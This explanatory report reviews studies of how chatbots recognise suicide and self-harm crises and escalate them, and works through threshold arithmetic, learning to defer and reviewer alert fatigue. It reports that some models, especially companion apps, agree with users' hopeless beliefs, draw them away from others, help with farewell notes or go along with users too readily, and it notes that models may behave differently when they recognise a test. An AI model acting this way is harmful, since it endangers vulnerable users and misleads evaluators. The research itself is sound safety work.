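*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and finalised an AI-drafted list of criteria for a good reply in each conversation. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, 70.3% of those for pointing to suitable help and 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Recognition scores ranged from 20.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 93.3% for the best model.

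In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one for pointing to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article from October, appears to draw on this finding when it reports that chatbots spot distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The article makes the failure sound more complete than it was. Rein and colleagues examined a sample of 200 conversations with this failure and found that 18% offered no route to human help in the final reply, and 5.5% offered none at any point. Most of the others gave incomplete or generic guidance.

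The models also scored about the same when the danger was greater. They met 70.0% of the weighted criteria when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it. One model sent an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations with growing agitation but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues took this as a sign that safety filters can react to the wrong signal.

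Models scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on single messages. The researchers could not tell whether length caused the gap, because the longer conversations may have been harder for other reasons. Nearly all of the longer conversations had only three user messages.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used longer, 20-turn conversations. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. They tested four general-purpose chatbots and two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, which are designed for an ongoing relationship with the user. A language model played six people, including teenagers and an elderly widow, who had either passive thoughts of suicide or an explicit plan. GPT-5.4 judged all 960 conversations.

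| | Crisis fully recognised, passive thoughts | Crisis fully recognised, explicit plan | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 76.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 96.7% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% | 85.0–92.5% |

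Harmful behaviour included agreeing with hopeless beliefs and drawing the user away from other people. A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still respond badly, as Grok did.

Character.AI recognised the crisis less often when the user had a plan, although a handoff needs it to recognise those crises more often. The scoring may explain part of the decline, because a chatbot lost its "recognised" score if it missed a single message about planning, however well it handled the others. This rule would mostly lower scores for conversations with users who had a plan. GPT-5.4 judged the responses using definitions that six experts had reviewed, but the review did not test whether it applied them correctly. GPT-5.4 also judged GPT-5.5, a model from the same company. The gap between the companion apps and the two safest chatbots is probably too large for problems with the judging to explain, but the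 smaller differences are less certain.

Chatbots also have trouble with indirect signs of a crisis. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. The six leading models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed slowly.

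Users may also reveal distress through the tasks they request. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that in Transluce's test with simulated users, most models were too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-themed fiction, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies suggested seeking support but also supplied what the user had asked for.

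A crisis is harder still to detect in people who do not think they are ill. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that someone with mania may want to discuss a grand plan and never mention their mental health. An audit of nine chatbots found the most concerning behaviour with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

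Asking a direct question would clear up some of these cases, but chatbots often don't ask. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) studied VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, developed at Spring Health, a US mental health company. In the test, one language model plays the user and another judges the chatbot. According to the judging model, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the chatbot failed half the time to establish whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. The Dutch telephone staff who missed a child's head injury made the same kind of mistake.

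Newer models are not consistently better at triage. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four families. Overall accuracy rose by 25.0 percentage points for Gemini Pro and 6.8 for Grok, but fell by 5.4 for Claude Sonnet and 2.7 for GPT-5. The share of emergencies caught rose in two families, fell in one and stayed the same in the other. Weilnhammer and colleagues collected most of these answers in March 2026, and Liao and colleagues did their work between May and July. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, so these results may not describe the chatbots people use now.

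### Adding a separate safety system

In most of these tests, the chatbot had to notice danger while also carrying on the conversation. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe a system that takes over the job of noticing. All but one of them work for Sword Health, the company that built it. The system has three parts:

1. A small classifier reads each new message together with the whole conversation so far. It labels the message as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. Its developers tuned it to miss as few crises as possible, at the cost of more false alarms.
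2. A larger model, GPT-5-chat, checks each flagged message against a written policy. It looks for signs of current danger, and dismisses figures of speech, academic questions and accounts of past events that carry no present risk.
3. If GPT-5-chat confirms the risk, the system adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt before the chatbot replies. The instructions draw on clinical guidelines and differ for self-harm and harm to others. When the signs are ambiguous, they tell the chatbot to ask for clarification first. The system also keeps track of the alert over the following turns, so that the chatbot neither drops the subject nor starts the protocol again with every message.

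The system improves the chatbot's replies, but no human receives the case. Areias and colleagues call a suitable reply "proper escalation", though it is closer to a well-judged referral. A company could send the confirmed cases to reviewers, but the study did not test that.

For the evaluation, a language model played 200 patients whose stories drew on real mental health posts from Reddit. It produced 662 conversations, some with the safety system on and some with it off. Five psychologists labelled the users' messages without knowing whether the safety system was on, and a conversation counted as risky if at least one of them saw a risk. The system had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85. It first flagged a risk an average of 1.9 turns after the psychologists did, although at least half the time there was no delay.

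The replies also improved. The estimated probability that a psychologist would judge a reply to be proper escalation rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba.

About three-quarters of the test conversations were risky, far more than in ordinary traffic. Flagging 15% of the safe conversations in ordinary traffic would overwhelm any team of reviewers. The system would probably flag a smaller share there, because the safe conversations in this test were about mental health problems and so were easy to mistake for a crisis. The researchers also ran the first two parts of the system on two sets of single messages written by people. These parts caught 88% of the risky messages in both sets and correctly passed 98% of the safe messages in one set and 94% in the other.

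That is slightly below the 92% for simulated conversations, which may have been easier in ways that are hard to see because GPT-5-chat adapted the patients' stories, carried out the second check and was one of the two chatbots tested. The evaluation also did not grade severity, so it cannot show whether the system would distinguish a passing thought of death from a plan for suicide that night.

### Agreement between clinicians

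All these accuracy figures depend on taking the judgement of some group of clinicians as correct, or on cases that clinicians approved. Four of the studies also measured how closely clinicians agreed with one another. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The studies used different statistics, so only large differences between the figures are meaningful.

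| | What the clinicians judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Areias and colleagues | Whether a conversation contained a risk, and of what kind | 0.79 |
| Bentley and colleagues | How safely a chatbot handled a conversation | 0.77 |
| Rein and colleagues | Whether a chatbot's final reply met specific criteria | 0.64 |
| Areias and colleagues | Which messages contained a risk | 0.60 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | How urgent a written case was, on four levels | 0.50 |
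| Rein and colleagues | How safe each reply in a conversation was | 0.03 |

Clinicians agree fairly well on whether a conversation contains a danger, but less well on how urgent a case is. They also agree less on exactly where in a conversation the danger appears or the chatbot goes wrong. Rein and colleagues had planned to measure how chatbots deteriorate from turn to turn, but abandoned the analysis because the agreement score was 0.03.

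In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, pairs of clinicians who read the same vignette chose the same level of urgency 63.1% of the time. They agreed least on the two middle levels, so some of the chatbots' apparent errors there may be reasonable readings of ambiguous cases. But the chatbots still did worst on intermediate cases when the researchers counted only vignettes on which at least 75% of clinicians agreed. The chatbots also under-triaged 8.1% of the trials that clinicians clearly considered emergencies, compared with 5.5% of those originally labeled as emergencies.

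The figure of 0.77 for VERA-MH came under favourable conditions. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained on the same scoring guide, filled in a detailed form and received feedback between rounds. They still disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. In the most common disagreement, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another as having a high potential for harm.

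A language model using the same form agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81. This supports using automated judges, which make it affordable to test thousands of conversations. However, the four judges that Bentley and colleagues tried detected only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful, so a chatbot can look somewhat safer in an automated test than it would to a panel of clinicians.

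### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users often give too much information. The messages in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the right rating. Real people leave out facts, and the chatbot has to ask for them. DistressBench could not test this skill properly because its users followed a fixed script, so their next message was the same whatever the chatbot asked.

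A language model playing a user can respond to questions, but it does not always portray the person the researchers intended. VERA-MH specified how openly each simulated user should talk about suicide, but clinicians who read the conversations saw the intended level of openness only 36.5% of the time. Their ratings matched the intended level of suicide risk more often, 71.6% of the time, and when they differed, clinicians usually rated the risk lower than intended. They found the users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems but less realistic in how they wrote, and some remarked that the users repeated themselves. A test may therefore include fewer guarded users, who are the hardest to detect, than its designers believe.

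Transluce tried to make its simulated users more lifelike by using anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic found by scanning real conversations. The companies did not share the conversations themselves. The patterns probably help, but outsiders cannot check how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

Simulated conversations are also short compared with months of daily use. Rein and colleagues separately collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to provoke failures in one Google model. The testers recorded at least one safety violation in 18 of them, most often the model going along with the user too readily. This shows that long conversations can go wrong, but not how often they do when nobody is trying to provoke a failure.

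Tests with simulated users may also understate the harm of over-triage, because they can't measure whether needless advice to seek emergency care discourages real people from confiding in the chatbot.

It is hard to tell whether results would be better or worse overall with real users. Complete test messages make the task easier, but scoring against a fixed answer can count reasonable advice as a mistake, as happened with the same-day advice in the ChatGPT Health dispute. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Several teams tested the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the consumer product's filters and banners.

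Telephone triage studies could look for callers in hospital records, although those records are imperfect. In these chatbot tests, a missed emergency is a mismatch between the chatbot's rating and someone else's. Because the users are simulated, no later event can show which rating was right.

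## Setting the threshold for escalation

In tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues, chatbots ranked written cases by urgency fairly well but put the boundaries between levels in the wrong places. Evidence about the person is enough to rank cases, but to place a boundary, a company also has to decide how much an escalation step helps someone in crisis and how much it harms someone who is not.

### The threshold formula

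Suppose a system puts the probability that a user is in a true crisis at p. Let B be the net benefit of escalating a true case, meaning how much better off the person is than if nobody had escalated it. Let C be the net harm of escalating a false one. On average, escalating brings a benefit of pB and a harm of (1 − p)C, so it is worth doing when

pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C).

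The escalation threshold is C/(B + C), where B is the benefit of a true escalation and C is the harm of a false one. If B is 19 times C, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Any threshold therefore implies a ratio of B to C. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, a doctor who treats everyone with at least a 5% risk of a disease implicitly considers an untreated case 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. A company that picks a threshold only to keep its reviewers' queue short implicitly sets such a ratio too.

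The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wanted to know how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it when no further test is available. A chatbot usually does have a further test, because it can ask the user a direct question, so the formula applies once the user has answered or once waiting for an answer has become dangerous.

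The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, and people disagree about that ratio. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula and describes the ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients.

The formula also works only if p is a real probability. The system's estimates should be calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the users it rates at 5% turn out to be in crisis. A classifier's raw score may not be calibrated, and tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues showed that a chatbot's stated confidence is little help. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) argues that suicide researchers have almost entirely overlooked calibration, even though poorly calibrated estimates lead to both too much and too little treatment.

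### A different threshold for each step

The values in this table are invented. They count the harm of needlessly showing one person a crisis line number as 1.

| Step | Benefit in a true case (B) | Harm in a false case (C) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis line number | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Have a reviewer read the conversation | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Notify a trusted contact | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |
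| Send the police | 2,000 | 3,000 | 60% |

If all four steps used a single threshold of 2%, the system would send the police to people with only a 2% chance of being in crisis. At 60%, it would withhold a crisis line number from someone with a 50% chance of being in danger.

The table compares each step with doing nothing, but in practice the alternative to a drastic step is often a milder one. Compared with notifying a contact, sending the police adds 1,000 to the benefit in a true case and 2,750 to the harm in a false one. Sending the police is then the better choice only if the probability that the case is true is above 2,750/3,750, or about 73%. If the contact has already failed to answer, notifying them is no longer an alternative, and the threshold drops back down.

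Companies can also change the threshold for an escalation step by redesigning the step. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with crisis lines. If automated monitoring detects a possible serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send a notice, which gives only the general reason and no details of the chat. OpenAI admits that a notice may not always reflect exactly what the user is going through. Leaving out the details reduces the harm of a mistaken notice, which justifies sending one at a lower probability of a real crisis. It may also reduce the benefit when the crisis is real, because the contact knows less about what is wrong.

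OpenAI's threshold for involving the police over violence against others is an "imminent and credible risk", according to *Our commitment to community safety*. The company has changed how it applies this threshold since a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had flagged the account of the person who later killed eight people there, but had not alerted the police because it judged that the activity did not meet its standard.

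In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said it had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. The wording of the threshold hardly changed, but OpenAI now needs less evidence to conclude that a user meets it.

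A lower threshold should catch more people who are planning violence, but it will also bring the police to more people who are not. Geist, as his title indicates, wanted the company to be more open instead of making more reports to the police. The shooting made the harm of a high threshold obvious, but the harm of a low one is harder to see because it is spread over many people whose needless encounters with the police may never become public.

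### A million users

In a hypothetical group of 1,000,000 weekly users, 1,500 are in crisis. This example uses OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% and assumes that everyone included in it is in a true crisis.

The example assumes a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of either 0.85 or 0.98. All three figures come from Areias and colleagues, but they reported a sensitivity of only 0.88 at the specificity of 0.98, so the middle column of the table is somewhat optimistic. The last column adds a second check, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, for everyone the more specific classifier flags.

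| | Specificity 0.85 | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.98, then a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises flagged | 1,380 | 1,380 | 1,242 |
| Crises missed | 120 | 120 | 258 |
| False alarms | 149,775 | 19,970 | about 1,000 |
| All flags | 151,155 | 21,350 | about 2,240 |
| PPV | 0.9% | 6.5% | 55% |

Raising specificity from 0.85 to 0.98 removes nearly 130,000 false alarms a week, but 14 of every 15 flags are still false. Specificity would have to reach about 0.9986 for half of the flags to be true without a second check. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

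The second check solves much of this problem, but it lowers overall sensitivity to about 83% (0.92 × 0.90) and raises the number of missed crises from 120 to 258. A company could recover some of the loss by lowering the classifier's cut-off and giving the second check more to read. With the less specific classifier, the same second check would raise PPV to only about 14%.

These figures assume that the two checks make mistakes independently, meaning the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the classifier has already flagged it. That is doubtful when both checks use the same text. Both might flag a novelist's draft of a farewell letter, for example. If the second check cleared only 70% of the classifier's false alarms instead of 95%, PPV would be 17%. At worst, it would clear none of the 19,970 false alarms and PPV would stay at about 6%, even though the second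 check's specificity across all users would still be 0.95.

Overall sensitivity falls less when both checks tend to miss the same guarded users, because the crises that reach the second check are then mostly the obvious ones. It could be as high as 90% in that case, but it falls to 82% if the checks miss entirely different people.

The two checks are more likely to make independent mistakes if the second uses new information, such as the user's reply to a direct question. Either way, a company should measure the second check's accuracy on conversations that the classifier has already flagged, because it may be much higher on ordinary conversations.

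Specificity measured on single conversations also overstates how well a classifier avoids false alarms over a whole week. Suppose each user has five conversations a week, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of safe conversations independently. It would then raise at least one false alarm for nearly 10% of the users who were not in crisis, or about 96,000 people instead of 19,970. In practice, the same users would probably trigger many of the false alarms, so the number would be lower.

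Under the invented thresholds above, a PPV of 0.9% would justify showing a crisis line number but not human review. A PPV of 6.5% would justify review, and 55% would justify notifying a contact but not sending the police. However, PPV is an average over everyone flagged, while the threshold applies to each person. A group with a PPV of 55% could include many people with a 90% chance of being in crisis and many others with a 5% chance, for whom notifying a contact would be a mistake.

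### A crisis now and a death later

All of this concerns a crisis that exists while the person is writing. A user who says they intend to die tonight has given evidence about the present, and someone can ask them about it. Researchers have tried for decades, with poor results, to predict whether a person will die by suicide in the coming months, which depends partly on things that have not happened yet.

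*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies covering more than 14 million people in five countries. Most had good overall accuracy, at 0.80 or above. But for most of them, the share of flagged people who died by suicide during the period studied (the PPV) was 1% or less.

Machine learning has not made suicide much easier to predict. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 53 studies. In the studies that followed groups of people to see who died by suicide, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who died (sensitivity) and correctly left unflagged 95% of those who did not (specificity). Of the people flagged, 6% died by suicide (PPV). *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues) had found a PPV of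 5.5% for older risk scales, although the two reviews covered different patients.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how positive predictive value (PPV) would vary with the base rate for an algorithm that flags true cases at ten times the rate it flags other people, which was about the best performance they found.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
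| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

A crisis handoff depends on predicting the next few hours or days, when far fewer of these events occur than in a year, so PPV would be lower still. Chatbot users as a whole are presumably closer to the top row than to the bottom one. The underlying research is also weak. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias. More complex modelling does not seem to solve the problem. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, flagging the 1% of visits with the highest predicted risk caught 18.2% of suicide attempts among mental health patients with the most complex model, compared with 16.0% with a much simpler one.

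In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff not to use risk scales or grades of low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. Care should depend on what the person needs. NICE still tells staff to establish as soon as possible whether there is immediate concern about the person's safety.

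Seyedsalehi and Fazel think critics have dismissed prediction too quickly, because a low PPV may not matter if the resulting step is harmless or has other benefits. They cite an economic study of US primary care, which found that safety planning with follow-up phone calls would be worth its cost at a PPV of only 0.8% for suicide attempts or 0.07% for suicide deaths. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, would need a PPV of 1.7% for attempts or 0.2% for deaths. As in the threshold formula, the cheaper step is justified at a lower probability.

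Some existing models appear to do well enough by that measure. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* found that the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths. Of the patients in that group, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by it. The group's risk was almost ten times the average. These percentages are only roughly comparable with the required PPVs because they come from different groups of patients.

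Fazel has a stake in the argument, having helped to develop a suicide prediction tool called OxSATS. But some of the criticism of NICE is hard to dismiss. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, note that the evidence review behind the guideline's advice included only two studies. Their own review gives prediction only limited support, though. Of 167 models, only 14 had been tested on data other than those used to develop them, and the researchers considered just five of those to have performed well.

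Both sides' arguments also depend on how well the resulting step works. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that C/(B + C) fails when the "disease" is the very outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, because it counts that outcome twice. They recommend then treating when the person's risk without treatment exceeds H/R, where H is the harm to each person treated and R is the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents.

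For example, suppose a follow-up call prevents one suicide in ten and harms each recipient as much as a one in 10,000 chance of death would. The threshold is then a suicide risk of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.1%. If the call prevented only one suicide in a hundred, the threshold would be 1%. *Suicide prediction models* (2019) concluded that there was too little evidence on how well preventive steps worked to determine the value of better prediction tools. It recommended judging each tool by its net benefit for a specific clinical decision.

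This evidence suggests that the safest policy for a chatbot is to escalate when a user shows signs of present danger, and never to withhold basic help because a model predicts that the user is unlikely to die. For example, a user who asks for a crisis line should get one even if their predicted risk is low.

### Learning to defer

The formula so far assumes that the human who takes over is always right. In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, a model learns both to make decisions and to recognise which ones it should pass to a human, taking into account how often that human is wrong.

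In an older approach, called rejection learning, a model passes on any case where its confidence is too low. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) argued that developers should instead train the model to improve the output of the whole system, including the human's decisions. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) state that the ideal rule is to defer when the human is at least as likely to be right as the model.

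Suppose a model's confidence is 70% for one conversation and 90% for another. A rejection rule with an 80% cut-off would pass only the first to reviewers. But if the first is in slang that reviewers often misread, so that they are right about such cases only 60% of the time, the model should keep it. If reviewers are right 97% of the time about cases like the second, the model should pass that one on despite its higher confidence.

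This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, which would be dangerous in a crisis. In the million-user example, a model that classified every user as "not in crisis" would be right 99.85% of the time but miss every user in crisis. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) linked deferral to cost-sensitive learning, in which some mistakes count for more than others. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also accounted for several experts and limits on their workload.

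The rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected harm. Suppose that missing a crisis is 20 times as bad as sending a needless notice to a trusted contact. A reviewer misses 10% of crises and wrongly sends a notice in 5% of other cases. In the table, one needless notice counts as 1 unit of harm.

| Probability of a crisis | Do nothing | Send a notice without review | Ask the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
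| 6.5% | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

At a 6.5% chance of crisis, asking the reviewer is by far the best option unless the review itself adds a loss of more than about 0.76. At 0.1%, doing nothing is better than asking, even if the review adds no loss. Among 1,000 such users, the reviewer would wrongly notify the contacts of about 50 people to find one in crisis. A reviewer who knew how rare crises were in that group might be more cautious about notifying contacts, but the example shows that adding a human is not automatically safer.

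A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the human's recent decisions were right and defers less when accuracy drops. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models performance as rising briefly while the person warms up and then falling as cases accumulate. Each case sent to the human makes later decisions less reliable, so the system holds back some cases to save the human's attention for harder ones. It also keeps the share of cases sent to the human within set limits.

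Both systems beat methods that assumed constant human accuracy, but both studies used simulated humans and tasks such as image classification. In crisis work, a system can learn how reliable a reviewer is only by finding out which of their decisions were right, and a company may never learn what happened to a user. Clinicians also vary greatly, as the NHS 111 research showed, so a system trained on a team's average could send a case to the wrong person. Finally, these methods measure a reviewer's value only by accuracy, but a reviewer who can talk to the user may do some good even when the original judgement was wrong.

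### How many false alarms a death is worth

Preventing one death does not justify an unlimited number of false alarms, even though death is final and the harm from most false alarms is not. If it did, B would be infinitely larger than C in the formula, and every threshold would be zero. Since nobody's probability of being in crisis is exactly zero, the system would have to take every step for every user, regardless of the classifier's output, and the police would visit all 1,000,000 people in the example.

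A more moderate position gives a death very great but limited weight. How much weight is easier to discuss with numbers. Suppose that one in 30 people in a true crisis would otherwise die by suicide, roughly in line with Litman's estimate for people at high risk, and that a given step prevents a tenth of those deaths. Taking the step in 300 true crises would then prevent one death on average. In the million-user example, the number of false alarms for each death prevented would be about:

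- 32,600 with a specificity of 0.85;
- 4,300 with a specificity of 0.98;
- 240 with the second check.

Saving one life seems to justify showing 32,600 people a crisis line number they didn't need, but not sending the police to 32,600 people who were not in crisis, because some police visits end in violence or a forced hospital stay. The same value placed on preventing a death can therefore support a very low threshold for showing the number and a high one for sending the police.

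False alarms can also lead to deaths. A user who has had a needless police visit may not tell anyone if they are later in crisis, and a reviewer busy with false alarms may reach a real crisis too late. C should include those deaths. Even if preventing deaths comes before everything else, the deaths that a lower threshold prevents still have to be compared with the deaths it causes, and nobody has measured how many it causes for chatbots.

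Some psychiatrists would avoid the trade-off by no longer basing interventions on risk assessment and aiming instead to give all patients an adequate standard of care. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) argues for this approach, citing a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false alarms and more than half of the suicides occurred among patients rated low risk. A chatbot can do something similar with simple steps, such as asking about safety and offering human support whenever a user seems distressed. It cannot involve reviewers or emergency services every time, because their capacity is limited and sending the police can cause harm.

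Someone has to choose a ratio for those steps. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's values in their formula, so a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has twice the threshold. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also expect thresholds to differ between patients, and suggest a higher one for hospital admission if the person has plenty of support at home. A chatbot company that applies one threshold to everyone ignores these differences. It could respect some of them by asking users in advance whom to contact and how readily, although what a person prefers when calm may not be what they want in a crisis.

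The company's own interests may lead it to set the threshold too low or too high. A death after a missed warning can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, which gives the company a reason to escalate too often, while the cost of employing reviewers gives it a reason to escalate too rarely. Neither is a good measure of the benefit or harm to the user. If companies published the ratio behind each threshold, clinicians and people who have been through a suicidal crisis could at least challenge it.

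## Keeping false alarms from wearing out reviewers

In the million-user example, a classifier with a specificity of 0.98 flags 21,350 people a week, and 14 of every 15 are not in crisis. If a company sends all of those conversations to human reviewers, the reviewers have to stay attentive through long runs of false alarms. Hospital staff have faced a similar problem for decades with software that warns them about risky prescriptions and deteriorating patients. When many of the warnings are false or unimportant, staff develop "alert fatigue" and respond to fewer of them, missing some that matter.

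### Why people stop responding to alerts

Reviewers with more alerts than time give each one less thought. Reviewers also stop trusting a source when they find that it is usually wrong, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how dismissing that source's alerts can then become a habit. Even reviewers who are trying hard tend to miss what they are looking for if it rarely appears.

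Doctors dismiss, or "override", most drug safety alerts. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found override rates of 49% to 96%. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found a similar range, 46.2% to 96.2%. Doctors at a hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

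A doctor may be right to override an alert, so a high override rate does not prove fatigue. For example, the alert may warn of an allergy to a drug that the patient has taken safely for years. Across the studies that assessed whether overrides were appropriate, experts judged that between 29.4% and 100% were. But five of the studies also looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

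Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. They tested whether clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded or because any alert loses its effect as people get used to it. The records supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

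If the 30% drop is causal and holds at every level, adding reminders eventually reduces the total number accepted. Two reminders would get 1.4 times as many acceptances as one (2 × 0.7), and three would get 1.47 times as many (3 × 0.7²), but four would get only 1.37 times as many (4 × 0.7³). However, the study compared clinicians instead of changing the number of reminders, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of the drop. Ancker and colleagues also found no effect of workload, but they measured it by patients and visits per year, which is a poor indicator of how rushed a clinician was on a particular day.

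These findings only partly apply to crisis reviewers. A drug alert interrupts a doctor's other work, whereas reading flagged conversations is the reviewer's job. But reviewers can still become overloaded, and they have as much reason as doctors to distrust a classifier whose flags are usually wrong.

### Alerts that keep coming back

Software that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is more like a chatbot's classifier because it reassesses the same person again and again. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model triggered alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. About one in eight of the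 patients it flagged had sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, its positive predictive value (PPV) was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Staff would still have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

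The second figure is much worse because it is calculated per alert rather than per patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, made the same comparison at three hospitals near Boston. Of the patients the model flagged, 14.5% developed sepsis, but only about 4% of its alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one. If a chatbot company's classifier flags the same users repeatedly, reporting PPV per user could likewise make its reviewers' work look much easier than it is.

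### Missing what rarely appears

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in radiologists and airport security staff.

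Reviewers see only flagged cases, so the prevalence of crises among the cases they review is the PPV of the flags. In the million-user example, a second automated check raised it from 6.5% to 55%. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets in laboratory searches when prevalence is 10% or below, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The second check would therefore reduce reviewers' workload and probably also help them recognise the crises they see.

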